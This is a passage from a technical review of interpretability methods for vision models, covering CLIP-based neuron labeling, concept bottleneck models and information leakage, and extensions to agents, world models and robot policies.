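On real photos, however, it had the highest correlation of the four methods tested on both scene networks (0.064 and 0.057, compared with 0.051 and 0.036 for LINE). ImageNet's class names suit these networks least, so a method without a list should have its largest advantage there. The evidence for free descriptions is still mixed, because two methods that write descriptions with large language models scored below CLIP-Dissect in the crowd-sourced test on ImageNet networks.

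A caption describes existing images, so it can't show which part of them the neuron responds to. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) describes MAIA, an agent that runs experiments to find out. It is a multimodal language model with tools for finding, generating and editing images, and it tests and revises its hypothesis about a unit before settling on a description. For a neuron labeled "zebra", an agent like this could generate an image of a striped shirt, or edit the stripes out of a photo of a zebra, and check the neuron's activations. OpenMAIA does the same with open-source models.

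Such experiments address both missing words and spurious labels, because the agent can word its hypothesis freely and then try to disprove it. But they work only if the language model proposes the right hypothesis and the image tools produce a fair test. LINE also depends on both. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect this dependence to be a problem in medical and satellite imaging, where good image and text generators may not exist. Even on ordinary scenes, when they tried to remove labeled objects from photos, the editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed something else.

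Experiments also take much more computation than looking up CLIP scores in a table. Image generation takes 88% of LINE's computing time, and an agent may need many rounds of experiments for one unit. Stammer and colleagues consider MAIA impractical for a sparse autoencoder with thousands of latents.

### Choosing the latents first and naming them last

Stammer and colleagues' method, AnyBottle, reduces the number of units that need a name. It starts with an SAE whose 8,192 latents have no labels, and with a small ordinary classifier, the "teacher", trained on the same image features. It then builds a bottleneck from a few latents by repeatedly looking for what the current selection lacks.

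In each round, the method finds the images on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's. Within these images, it looks for regions that matter to the teacher but not to the bottleneck. The latents most active there become candidates. Let $R$ be the part of the teacher's output that a least-squares fit on the selected latents can't explain, and let $c_j$ be the activations of latent $j$ on all the training images. The method adds the candidate with the highest score

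$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert}$$

Suppose there are one class and four images, and the unexplained part is 0.5 on the first two images and −0.5 on the other two. A latent with an activation of 1 on the first two images and 0 on the other two scores $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. A latent that is active only on the first image scores 0.5. One that is equally active on all four scores 0, because it can't distinguish them.

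On Imagenette, an easy set of ten ImageNet classes, the 11th round added a latent for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and the 15th added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. The latents were described only after they were selected, so the method could find both features without a predefined word for either.

The final number of latents depends on the task. It was 34 for Imagenette, 37 for a set of ten dog breeds, 166 for 102 kinds of flowers, and 447 for seven kinds of skin lesions. The bottlenecks came within about two percentage points of the teacher's accuracy on the dogs and the skin lesions, and matched or slightly exceeded it on most other datasets. On five of the six datasets, a linear classifier on all the active latents used 16 to 60 times as many latents as the bottleneck.

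AnyBottle replaces the word list with the SAE's dictionary, so it can't select a feature that the SAE never learned, even if the teacher relies on it. To check for such gaps, Stammer and colleagues measure how much of the variance in the teacher's output the selected latents explain. If this share levels off well below 100%, something is missing, but this measure can't identify it. Their SAE, trained on general web images, worked poorly for skin lesions until they trained it further on that task.

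The method also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognizes a class by its usual background, AnyBottle will select a latent for the background.

MAIA assigns the names in the last step, so they still depend on what its language model and image tools can express. Nobody has verified the names yet. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check each one, which is manageable for the 34 Imagenette latents but much more work for the skin-lesion model's 447.

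## Why can a bottleneck classify well with irrelevant words?

A linear concept bottleneck can classify well with irrelevant words because its final layer can undo its concept layer. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features. Given enough of these sums, the final layer can recover the features and classify from them, whatever the words are. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their linear bottlenecks reached more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with a vocabulary of random strings such as "hboxpfschan".

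High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck's scores measure the concepts they are named after. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score contains information beyond the named concept that helps predict the class.

### Undoing the concept layer

In a label-free bottleneck, the concept layer turns $d$ features $f(x)$ into $M$ scores, $s = W_c f(x)$. Suppose that an ordinary linear classifier on the same features computes the class scores $V f(x) + b$. If $W_c$ has full column rank, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others, then some matrix $W_c^{+}$ satisfies $W_c^{+} W_c = I$. It follows that

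$$V f(x) + b = (V W_c^{+})\, s + b$$

If $W_c$ has full column rank, which requires at least as many words as features, a final layer with the weights $V W_c^{+}$ makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary classifier. The words influence which $W_c$ the model learns, but any $W_c$ of full column rank allows these predictions.

As an invented example, take a backbone with two features, $f_1$ for fur and $f_2$ for wheels. A classifier tells cats from cars by computing $f_1 - f_2$, and a positive result means "cat". Now insert a bottleneck with the arbitrary words "tax" and "Tuesday", whose scores happen to be

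$$s_{\text{tax}} = 2f_1 + f_2, \qquad s_{\text{Tuesday}} = f_1 + f_2$$

The final layer can compute $2 s_{\text{tax}} - 3 s_{\text{Tuesday}}$, which equals $f_1 - f_2$. For a photo with $f_1 = 3$ and $f_2 = 1$, the "tax" score is 7 and the "Tuesday" score is 4, so the result is $14 - 12 = 2 = 3 - 1$. The prediction is right, but in the explanation "tax" counts as evidence for "cat" and "Tuesday" counts as evidence against it. This method fails only if one score is always a fixed multiple of the other, because the second word then adds no information.

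Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free model for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts over 2,048 features, more than enough to recover the features. Their Places365 model, with 2,202 concepts, has barely enough. The models for birds and the CIFAR datasets have fewer concepts than features, so they can recover the features only in part. Having enough concepts doesn't guarantee full column rank, since near-synonyms produce nearly parallel rows in $W_c$. But the dense version of the ImageNet model was only about two points less accurate than the original network, so its concept layer keeps most of the useful information.

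The sparse final layer limits the effect. The weights $V W_c^{+}$ would normally have thousands of nonzero values per class, but the label-free model allows only 25 to 35. It therefore has to approximate each class's direction with about 30 rows of $W_c$. This is easier if some rows point in a useful direction, as those for relevant words can. However, training selects the 30 rows from thousands, so even an arbitrary word list includes some useful ones.

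Oikarinen and colleagues also measured accuracy with some or all of their filters switched off. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.26% with all five filters and 86.56% with none. On ImageNet, it was 71.89% with all of them, 71.93% when the list could include near-copies of the class names, and 71.88% when the model kept neurons that matched CLIP's scores poorly. The ImageNet differences are within the variation between training runs. The CIFAR-10 difference is larger than that variation, but only 0.3 points. If the model depended heavily on what its words mean, the class names should have helped a lot, but they added only about 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on ImageNet. This is a mild test, though, because most of the list stayed the same each time.

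### Random words and random strings

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, found a similar effect with real words. They built each attribute from one to five random English words, scored bird photos against the attributes with CLIP, and trained a linear classifier on the scores. With 512 attributes, which is also the number of features in their version of CLIP, random words did as well as attributes written by GPT-3. Halving the number of attributes made little difference, but with 64, accuracy with random words fell sharply.

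Their explanation is that the embeddings of random words are almost at right angles to one another, so 512 of them preserve nearly all the information in a 512-number image embedding. Related phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" have similar embeddings and preserve less. Related phrases did worse than random words in long lists but better in very short ones, so the meaning of the words matters most when there are few of them. The researchers also searched for short lists that work well and found 32 attributes that classified the 200 bird species with 60.27% accuracy. LaBo needed 200 attributes for about the same result (60.93%).

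*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is often mentioned alongside these experiments, but it studied zero-shot classification with CLIP. Adding details from GPT-3 to each class name, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", raised CLIP's average accuracy on eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.56%. The paper's method, WaffleCLIP, replaced the details with random words and characters and reached 58.57%. Every description still contains the class name, so this isn't a bottleneck and the rank argument doesn't apply. The gain seems to come from averaging over many variants of the description. GPT-3's details did help when added to random ones and a general term such as "food", raising accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%.

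Tapli and colleagues tested trained bottlenecks with the random strings and with words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. The five most important concepts for one photo were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle". To stop the layers from merging into one linear map, they added a second linear step to the concept layer and set negative values to zero between the two steps. Random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

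This makes the model more sensitive to its words, but it doesn't solve the problem. Accuracy falls from about 85% with a relevant list to about 60% with nonsense words, while guessing would give 1%. The scores are still continuous numbers that can carry extra information, and Tapli and colleagues say their models need further tests for leakage.

They also propose a check to run on a list before training. For each image, it takes the 100 words that a CLIP-like model scores highest, turns the scores into probabilities and computes their entropy. The entropy is low when a few words stand out and reaches its maximum, 4.61, when all 100 fit equally well. For ImageNet photos, the average was 3.66 with GPT-3's list, 4.50 with Roman law words and 4.57 with random strings. For birds, it was 4.31 with the human-written attributes and 4.49 with Roman law words, so the check is much less decisive for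 fine distinctions.

### Counting the words that each class uses

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how much a completely random bottleneck loses. They fill $W_c$ with random numbers, so there are no words at all, and ask how well a linear classifier on the $k$ random scores can copy one that uses the $d$ features. If $w$ contains the original classifier's weights and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction, the expected squared error is at most

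$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 & \text{if } k < d \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } k \ge d \end{cases}$$

When $k \ge d$, the rank argument applies again, because a random matrix of that shape almost certainly has full column rank. When $k < d$, the loss shrinks gradually as $k$ increases. With half as many scores as features, the limit is half of what it would be with no scores.

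Since a long list can hide this effect, Srivastava and colleagues propose to compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC). This is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\bigl[(W_F)_{ij} \neq 0\bigr]$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. If one class uses four concepts and another uses six, the NEC is 5. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the average over six levels from 5 to 30. VLG-CBM is their own model, trained on an object detector's annotations.

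| Bottleneck | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, NEC 5 | 67.55% | 29.52% | 41.49% | 68.91% |
| Random, average | 77.45% | 47.21% | 61.97% | 73.44% |
| Label-free, NEC 5 | 84.05% | 56.52% | 60.30% | 53.51% |
| Label-free, average | 85.43% | 62.24% | 67.92% | 69.11% |
| VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | 88.55% | 65.73% | 73.15% | 75.79% |
| VLG-CBM, average | 88.63% | 66.48% | 73.98% | 75.82% |

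On ImageNet, the label-free model's lead over the random bottleneck is 19 points at an NEC of 5 but only 6 points on average, so a strict limit makes it easier to see what the words contribute. On CUB, however, the random bottleneck beats the label-free one even with five concepts per class. The backbone had already learned to separate these bird species, so almost any combination of its features carries a lot of information about the species. A low NEC therefore may not prevent leakage if the backbone was trained on the same classes.

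A low NEC also makes short explanations more accurate. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class on CUB, which changed 49% of the ordinary label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's at an NEC of 5.

VLG-CBM has its own possible source of leakage. For each training image, the detector checks only for the concepts that a language model listed for that image's class. If "a red head" is on the list for one woodpecker but not for another, photos of the second are labeled as lacking a red head even when one is visible. The concept layer therefore learns from annotations that can reveal the class.

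### Expert words with machine annotations

Whereas the experiments above varied the words, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the annotations. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, they gave LaBo, the label-free method and VLG-CBM the same expert-written vocabularies and compared them with an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on human annotations.

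The experiments used three datasets. Shapes3d has synthetic scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to tell whether a scene contains a red pill shape. CelebA has photos of celebrities, and the task is to predict the recorded gender from 39 other attributes. CUB has 112 bird attributes.

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If $\mathrm{gap}_\ell$ is the second classifier's F1 minus the first's, then

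$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell,\, 0)$$

where $Z$ is 1 minus the average F1 with true values. Suppose there are two concepts, the true values give an F1 of 0.5 and then 0.9, and the scores give 0.8 and then 0.9. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, $Z$ is 0.3, and the leakage is $0.3/(2 \times 0.3) = 0.5$. The first concept's score predicts the class better than the concept itself could, so it must contain something else.

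Disentanglement measures whether each score carries information about only one concept. A random forest predicts the true concepts from the scores. A score's disentanglement is 1 if it helps predict a single concept and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally.

| Dataset and model | Class F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d, human annotations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
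| Shapes3d, LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d, label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d, VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA, human annotations | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CelebA, LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| CelebA, label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CelebA, VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB, human annotations | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
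| CUB, LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| CUB, label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CUB, VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Debole and colleagues conclude that class accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. On Shapes3d, the clearest case, the label-free model classifies nearly perfectly but has poor concepts. On CUB, it classifies better than VLG-CBM, although its concepts are far worse. On CelebA, all three automated models classify slightly better than the one with human annotations.

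The concept AUC values are safer for comparing models than for judging one model alone, because they may not be on the standard AUC scale. On that scale, 0.5 means chance, and values such as 0.25 would mean that the scores are systematically reversed. The low leakage on CUB is also less reassuring than it looks, because the measure counts only cases where the scores classify better than the true concept values, and on CUB the true attributes are enough to identify the species.

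Poor annotations explain part of the result. Measured against human annotations, CLIP's had an average precision of 0.32 on Shapes3d, 0.58 on CelebA and 0.53 on CUB. The detector that VLG-CBM uses reached 0.97 on CUB, the one dataset where VLG-CBM learned good concepts, but only 0.18 on Shapes3d. Leakage can still occur with human annotations, as it did on CelebA (0.41).

### Why an incomplete list invites leakage

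A concept list is complete if, once the true values of its concepts $C$ are known, the image $X$ adds no information about the class $Y$, or $I(Y; X \mid C) = 0$. Most lists are incomplete, so a model that used only the listed concepts would be less accurate than one that used the whole image. Training for accuracy therefore favors using any extra information about the class in the concept scores.

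The usual training doesn't remove that information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the objective requires each score to predict its concept but allows it to contain other information. In principle, a score could encode the entire image and still meet the objective.

In a label-free model, the concept layer is trained without class labels, so training doesn't push it to add class information. But CLIP's scores already vary with much more than the presence of the named concept. Two photos without a hat might score 0.18 and 0.21 for "a hat" because only the second shows a person, and the final layer can use that difference to classify them.

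Almudévar and colleagues tested models that had to name an object's shape in synthetic scenes, using concepts that covered only its color and size. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 100% accuracy, so its scores for color and size must also have encoded the shape. The researchers then added a penalty that pulls each score toward 3 when its concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent, which limits how much other information the score can carry. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 30.1%, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four shapes.

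The same penalty had a smaller effect on photos. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% on CUB and from 73.8% to 70.5% on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-10, the information about attributes left off the list fell only from 18.5% to 17.6% of the total. Almudévar and colleagues see the lower accuracy as a sign that the predictions rely less on unlisted information, not as a failure.

### The case for keeping some leakage

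*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. It argues that if concept lists are nearly always incomplete, a model without leakage will nearly always be less accurate than it could be, and few people will use it. The paper therefore argues for "benign leakage", in which the model keeps the information missing from the list, but separately from the part of each score that changes when a user corrects the concept.

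To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. It replaces every concept with its true value $c$, leaves any other information in place, and asks the model to predict the class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}_y\bigl(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $g$ produces the concept scores and any extra units, $f$ predicts the class, and $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the usual classification loss. The model is then more likely to respond sensibly when a user supplies correct values.

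The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. It compared a model that had 500 unnamed units alongside the concepts with one that had no unnamed units and was trained to avoid leakage. They predicted the concepts about equally well (AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%, respectively), but the model with unnamed units classified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for the other. It also benefited more from corrections. For a typical class, 4.3 of its five largest weights went to the same concepts as in the other model, but only 2.0 did when it was trained without its extra training term. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when the concept list is incomplete, but adding the term restored the response in the models tested.

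This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it is less convincing about explanations. The 26-point gain in accuracy comes from information outside the 22 concepts, and the five largest weights don't show how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the model without leakage explains no more while classifying worse. That is fair if the reader can see which part of a decision is unexplained. A chart can show the total contribution of separate unnamed units, such as those in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' second path or the unnamed vectors that Shang and colleagues add. Leakage into a score named "a hat" is much worse for someone who wants to read the model's decisions, because the chart shows the extra information as part of the contribution from hats.

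The remedy also needs the true concept values for the training images. Researchers build label-free models because they lack those values, so they can apply the remedy only by relying on CLIP's annotations.

### Tests where the true concepts are known

With real datasets, it is rarely clear whether a wrong prediction comes from a missing concept, a bad annotation or leakage. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Measuring What Matters* by generating their own images of two fictional types of robot. A known rule determines each robot's type from body features such as the shape of its feet.

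In one experiment, the concept list came from a sample that contained only six of the ten foot types, so 40% of the test robots had feet that no concept described. Correcting every listed concept didn't make up for the missing ones. An ordinary concept bottleneck model still classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With the complete list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

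Leakage didn't fully replace it either. One design, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a vector that can hold extra information. A separate classifier could read the shape of the unfamiliar feet from these vectors with 99% accuracy, but the model itself made little use of this information. It encoded the shape differently for familiar and unfamiliar feet, so what it had learned from the familiar ones didn't carry over. This is a problem for the defense of leakage, because information in a model isn't always in a form that its final layer can use.

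Correcting every concept to its true value made the label-free models less accurate. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% with CLIP's annotations of the incomplete list, from 72.7% to 64.1% with a list written by a language model, and from 74.2% to 68.4% with single words chosen by CLIP.

To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer for that concept. This changes none of the answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had relied on the exact values of the scores, which any correction erases. Part of the drop could also arise because the final layer was never trained on yes-or-no values. Retraining it on them would separate the two causes. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets, so it isn't limited to drawings of robots, which CLIP may be unusually poor at annotating. The check doesn't need any concept annotations,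 so it would also work for a label-free model trained on ordinary photos.

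## Do these methods work on agents and world models?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of a CLIP vocabulary on the hidden neurons of a game-playing agent or the latent states of a world model. Studies of agents use predefined concept lists, but they take the labels from chess programs, simulators or a robot's sensors. CLIP's labels will probably be less reliable on agents than on image classifiers, because much of what an agent keeps track of doesn't appear in any single image.

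### What a latent state contains

An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Some agents, such as DreamerV3, have a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, so that the agent can practice on imagined sequences. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), DreamerV3's latent state combines a memory $h_t$, which carries information over from earlier steps, with a state $z_t$, which the model infers from the current observation during training and predicts during imagination. The model uses this latent state to reconstruct the picture and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

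An image classifier's activations depend only on the photo, but an agent's activations can differ even when the picture is the same. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent sorts objects into buckets and learns only whether each move was accepted. The board doesn't show the rule, so the agent has to infer it from earlier moves.

Activations can also contain plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found neurons that represent planned moves in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In a self-driving model, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) found groups of SAE latents that tend to be active together. The groups separated turns from driving straight, and slow driving from fast. A single frame shows neither the car's speed nor its intended route. Some quantities can't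 be pictured, such as the "confusion" that *Reading the Room* (2026) looks for as a direction in a small DreamerV3's memory.

Researchers can connect an agent or world model to CLIP in three ways. They can score its neurons against CLIP on recorded frames, fit a map from its latent states into CLIP's embedding space, or decode a latent state into an image and describe the image.

### Scoring neurons on recorded frames

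CLIP-Dissect needs no changes to run on an agent. The probe set is the frames the agent saw, and each neuron's label describes what the frames show when that neuron is active.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when a pendulum swings right and 0 when it swings left. The probe set has 1,000 pairs of identical pictures, one from each direction of swing. CLIP gives both pictures in a pair the same scores, so every word has the same average score on the active and inactive pictures, and its correlation with the neuron is zero. CLIP-Dissect would still return a word. If instead the pictures of swings to the right happened to show a window behind the pendulum more often, the label might be "window".

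CLIP also has trouble with some frames that do show the relevant objects. *Reward-Zero* (2026) used CLIP to measure progress in robot tasks, by checking whether a frame's score rose as the robot came closer to its goal. The score rose in 13 of 18 cases. Scores were noisier when the important objects were small or partly hidden.

The closest existing system is a concept bottleneck for driving, presented in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023). Its vocabulary has 643 entries, such as "clear skies", and combines traffic scene descriptions written by GPT-3.5 with human descriptions from a driving dataset. CLIP scores each video frame against this list, and a transformer uses the scores from several frames to predict the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead, so it can use changes over time.

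On highway videos, the average error in distance was 0.97 meters with the concept scores and 7.95 meters with CLIP's image features. For steering, the error was 0.7 with the concept scores and 0.03 with the image features. The concept scores are computed from CLIP's embeddings, so they can't add information about the frame. The large differences probably reflect how well each model trained.

The transformer also receives the car's recent speed, steering angle and distance as numbers. A decision to brake could therefore depend mostly on the last measured distance, even if the explanation shows "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity". Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc models have a similar second path, which contributes to each decision without using the concept vocabulary.

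The system is also built around its concept vocabulary from the start. *LICORICE* (2024) is an alternative that doesn't use CLIP. It inserts a bottleneck into an agent's policy, the network that chooses the agent's actions. It requires example situations labeled with the correct concepts, but is designed to need few of them.

### What a linear map drops

The second approach applies Moayeri and colleagues' linear map to an agent by predicting each frame's CLIP embedding from the agent's latent state. It gives concept names to the part of the latent state that helps predict what the frame looks like.

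Let $s$ be a latent state with 1,024 numbers and $W$ a map to an embedding with 512. The rank of $W$ is at most 512, and its rank and the dimension of its null space add up to 1,024:

$$\dim\{n : Wn = 0\} = 1024 - \mathrm{rank}(W) \ge 512$$

The null space of $W$ therefore has at least 512 dimensions. For any $n$ in it, $W(s + n) = Ws$, so two latent states that differ only by $n$ get the same score for every word. A longer vocabulary doesn't help, because $W$ removes the difference before the states are compared with words.

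The minimum loss depends on how many dimensions the model's representation has. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) lists 1,536 for DreamerV3, 512 for TD-MPC2 and 192 for LeWM. A map to 512 dimensions must send at least 1,024 of DreamerV3's dimensions to zero, but needn't lose any from the other two. These counts can overstate the loss, since a model may not use all its dimensions.

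What matters more is which information the training preserves. Suppose a latent state consists of a position $p$ and a velocity $v$, which are uncorrelated and average zero, and the image embedding shows only the position, so $e = p$. If the map predicts $w_1 p + w_2 v$, its expected squared error is

$$(1 - w_1)^2\,\sigma_p^2 + w_2^2\,\sigma_v^2$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances. The error is smallest at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the fitted map drops velocity completely, even if the embedding has hundreds of unused dimensions. Now suppose that speed blurs the picture a little. The map then keeps some information about speed because it predicts the blur, and the closest word may be "blurry" instead of "fast".

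A general image model's features can also be a poor guide to what an agent needs. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) trained a navigation agent to predict future features as an extra task. Without this task, the agent collided in 18.05% of episodes. Predicting the features of a pretrained vision transformer raised the rate to 22.00%, while predicting features in a space the agent learned itself lowered it to 13.45%. The experiment didn't involve labels, but it suggests that the two kinds of features differ in ways that affect behavior.

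*CLIP-RL* (2025) offers an alternative to CLIP's embedding space. It applies CLIP's training method to pairs of instructions and policies, so that text ends up close to the behavior it describes. The resulting space doesn't depend on pictures, but it represents whole policies rather than single neurons.

### GenRL

The best evidence on how such maps behave comes from *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024), although its purpose is to instruct an agent, not to label its neurons. *GenRL* connects a world model to InternVideo2, a model similar to CLIP that embeds eight video frames at a time. Users can write any instruction, such as "spider running fast" for a four-legged robot, rather than choosing from a fixed vocabulary.

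GenRL works in the opposite direction to a labeling method:

1. InternVideo2 turns the instruction into a text embedding.
2. A small network called the aligner moves it closer to the embeddings of videos.
3. A second network, the connector, turns the result into a sequence of latent states.
4. The agent practices in the world model's imagination, with a higher reward the more its latent states resemble that sequence.

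The training videos don't need text descriptions. The connector learns from pairs of video embeddings and latent states, and the aligner learns to map noisy copies of a video embedding back to the original. The aligner is needed because there is a gap between image and text embeddings, as in CLIP. Without the aligner, the average score fell from 0.76 to 0.17, where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an expert.

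For comparison, the researchers also built a "reversed connector", which predicts an embedding from the latent state. This is the direction that labeling requires. It is a four-layer network and not a linear map, but it has the same objective, so it has no more incentive to keep information that the embedding lacks. They tried it with InternVideo2 and with SigLIP, which sees one frame at a time. The agent's reward was the similarity between the predicted embedding and the instruction. Grouping the paper's 14 main tasks by type gives these average scores:

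| Tasks | Reversed, single frames | Reversed, video | GenRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (3 tasks) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Walking and running (7 tasks) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen tasks (4 tasks) | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| All 14 tasks | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With single frames, the agent learned to stand but mostly failed to walk or run, as expected if the map kept posture and lost motion. But the loss of motion isn't the whole explanation, because the single-frame version also failed at kitchen tasks such as opening a microwave, where a picture can show the result, and the two embedding models differ in more than the number of frames.

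Video embeddings have limits too. InternVideo2 did not reliably distinguish forward flips from backward ones, so the researchers counted both as correct. If InternVideo2 were used to label neurons, one that responds to forward flips could easily be named "backflip". Eight frames are also too few to show a rule learned many moves earlier.

A system like GenRL could in principle test labels by turning each word into latent states and checking which neurons respond, much as CoSy does with generated images. Mazzaglia and colleagues didn't try this. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also goes from text to latent states, using a world model that takes descriptions of actions in ordinary language.

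### Describing a decoded picture

Many world models include a decoder that produces an image from the latent state. A person or a captioning model can then describe the image, with or without a fixed list of concepts. To name a single neuron, one could change its activation, decode the latent state before and after, and describe how the two images differ. The description may miss information that the agent uses but that doesn't appear in the images.

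GenRL is a clear example because its decoder receives only the part of the latent state that describes the current frame. Mazzaglia and colleagues designed the model to store information about time separately, in the memory. If two moments have the same current frame, the decoder produces the same image, whichever way the robot is moving. In the usual Dreamer design, the decoder also receives the memory, but training only requires it to reproduce the current frame.

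A decoded picture can also be too poor to describe. When Mazzaglia and colleagues trained GenRL on the video game Minecraft, the decoded pictures showed the right type of landscape but were blurry. They expect such pictures to be good enough for an instruction such as "navigate to a beach" but perhaps not for "attack a zombie".

Some newer world models have no decoder to reconstruct the image. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* compares DreamerV3 with two such variants, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer. NE-Dreamer predicts the next frame's embedding, while R2-Dreamer fits a linear projection of the latent state to the current frame's embedding. In both variants, the embeddings come from the agent's own image encoder and aren't connected to text.

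The results also depend on which part of the latent state a method reads. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) built artificial observations that contained a few slowly changing quantities and a much more variable distraction. A linear model could recover the quantities well from the observations, yet they could be missing from the trained state $z_t$. When the network could use both $z_t$ and the memory to answer questions, it could take the answers from the memory and leave $z_t$ occupied by the distraction.

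A decoder can output something other than an image. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* trained separate decoders that recovered depth, the layout of objects and the agent's own motion from its predicted latent states. Such decoders can reveal information that an image doesn't show, but someone has to choose the quantities in advance, so the method again relies on a predefined list.

### Robot policies with labels from a simulator

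A simulator stores the position and speed of every object, so it can provide labels for facts that no frame shows. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to name SAE latents in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some vocabulary entries describe the current situation, such as the robot holding the bowl, and others describe what the policy is about to do, such as "the gripper closing next".

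A latent is named after a concept only if the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the latent is active, and the latent is active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. If several concepts qualify, the latent is named after the one it covers best. The name then has to meet the same requirements on new attempts at the task.

One policy controlled two robot arms, and its concept list had 74 entries. These numbers show how many of those concepts had at least one unit that passed the test on new attempts. The ranges cover two training runs of the SAE, and high or low values of a neuron.

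| Units | Lifting a pot | Pressing a bell |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 37–39 | 16–23 |
| Neurons | 22–29 | 12–14 |
| Random directions | 14 | 12 |
| Latents with shuffled labels | 0 | 0 |

The latents did best, but only narrowly in one of the bell runs. The network may still represent a concept that no unit matched. On a physical robot, the SAE's latents matched only some of the concepts, while linear classifiers trained with labels could detect all of them from the same layer. The 5% requirement is also low, so a latent named "the gripper closing next" can be inactive most of the times the gripper is about to close.

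Ahmed and colleagues tested some names by holding a latent at a high value while the simulated robot moved. In the policy OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Activating the latent for one direction lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The name correctly described when the latent was active, but it would have misled anyone who used it to control the robot. Comparing activations with labels, whether from CLIP or a simulator, could not have revealed the reversal.

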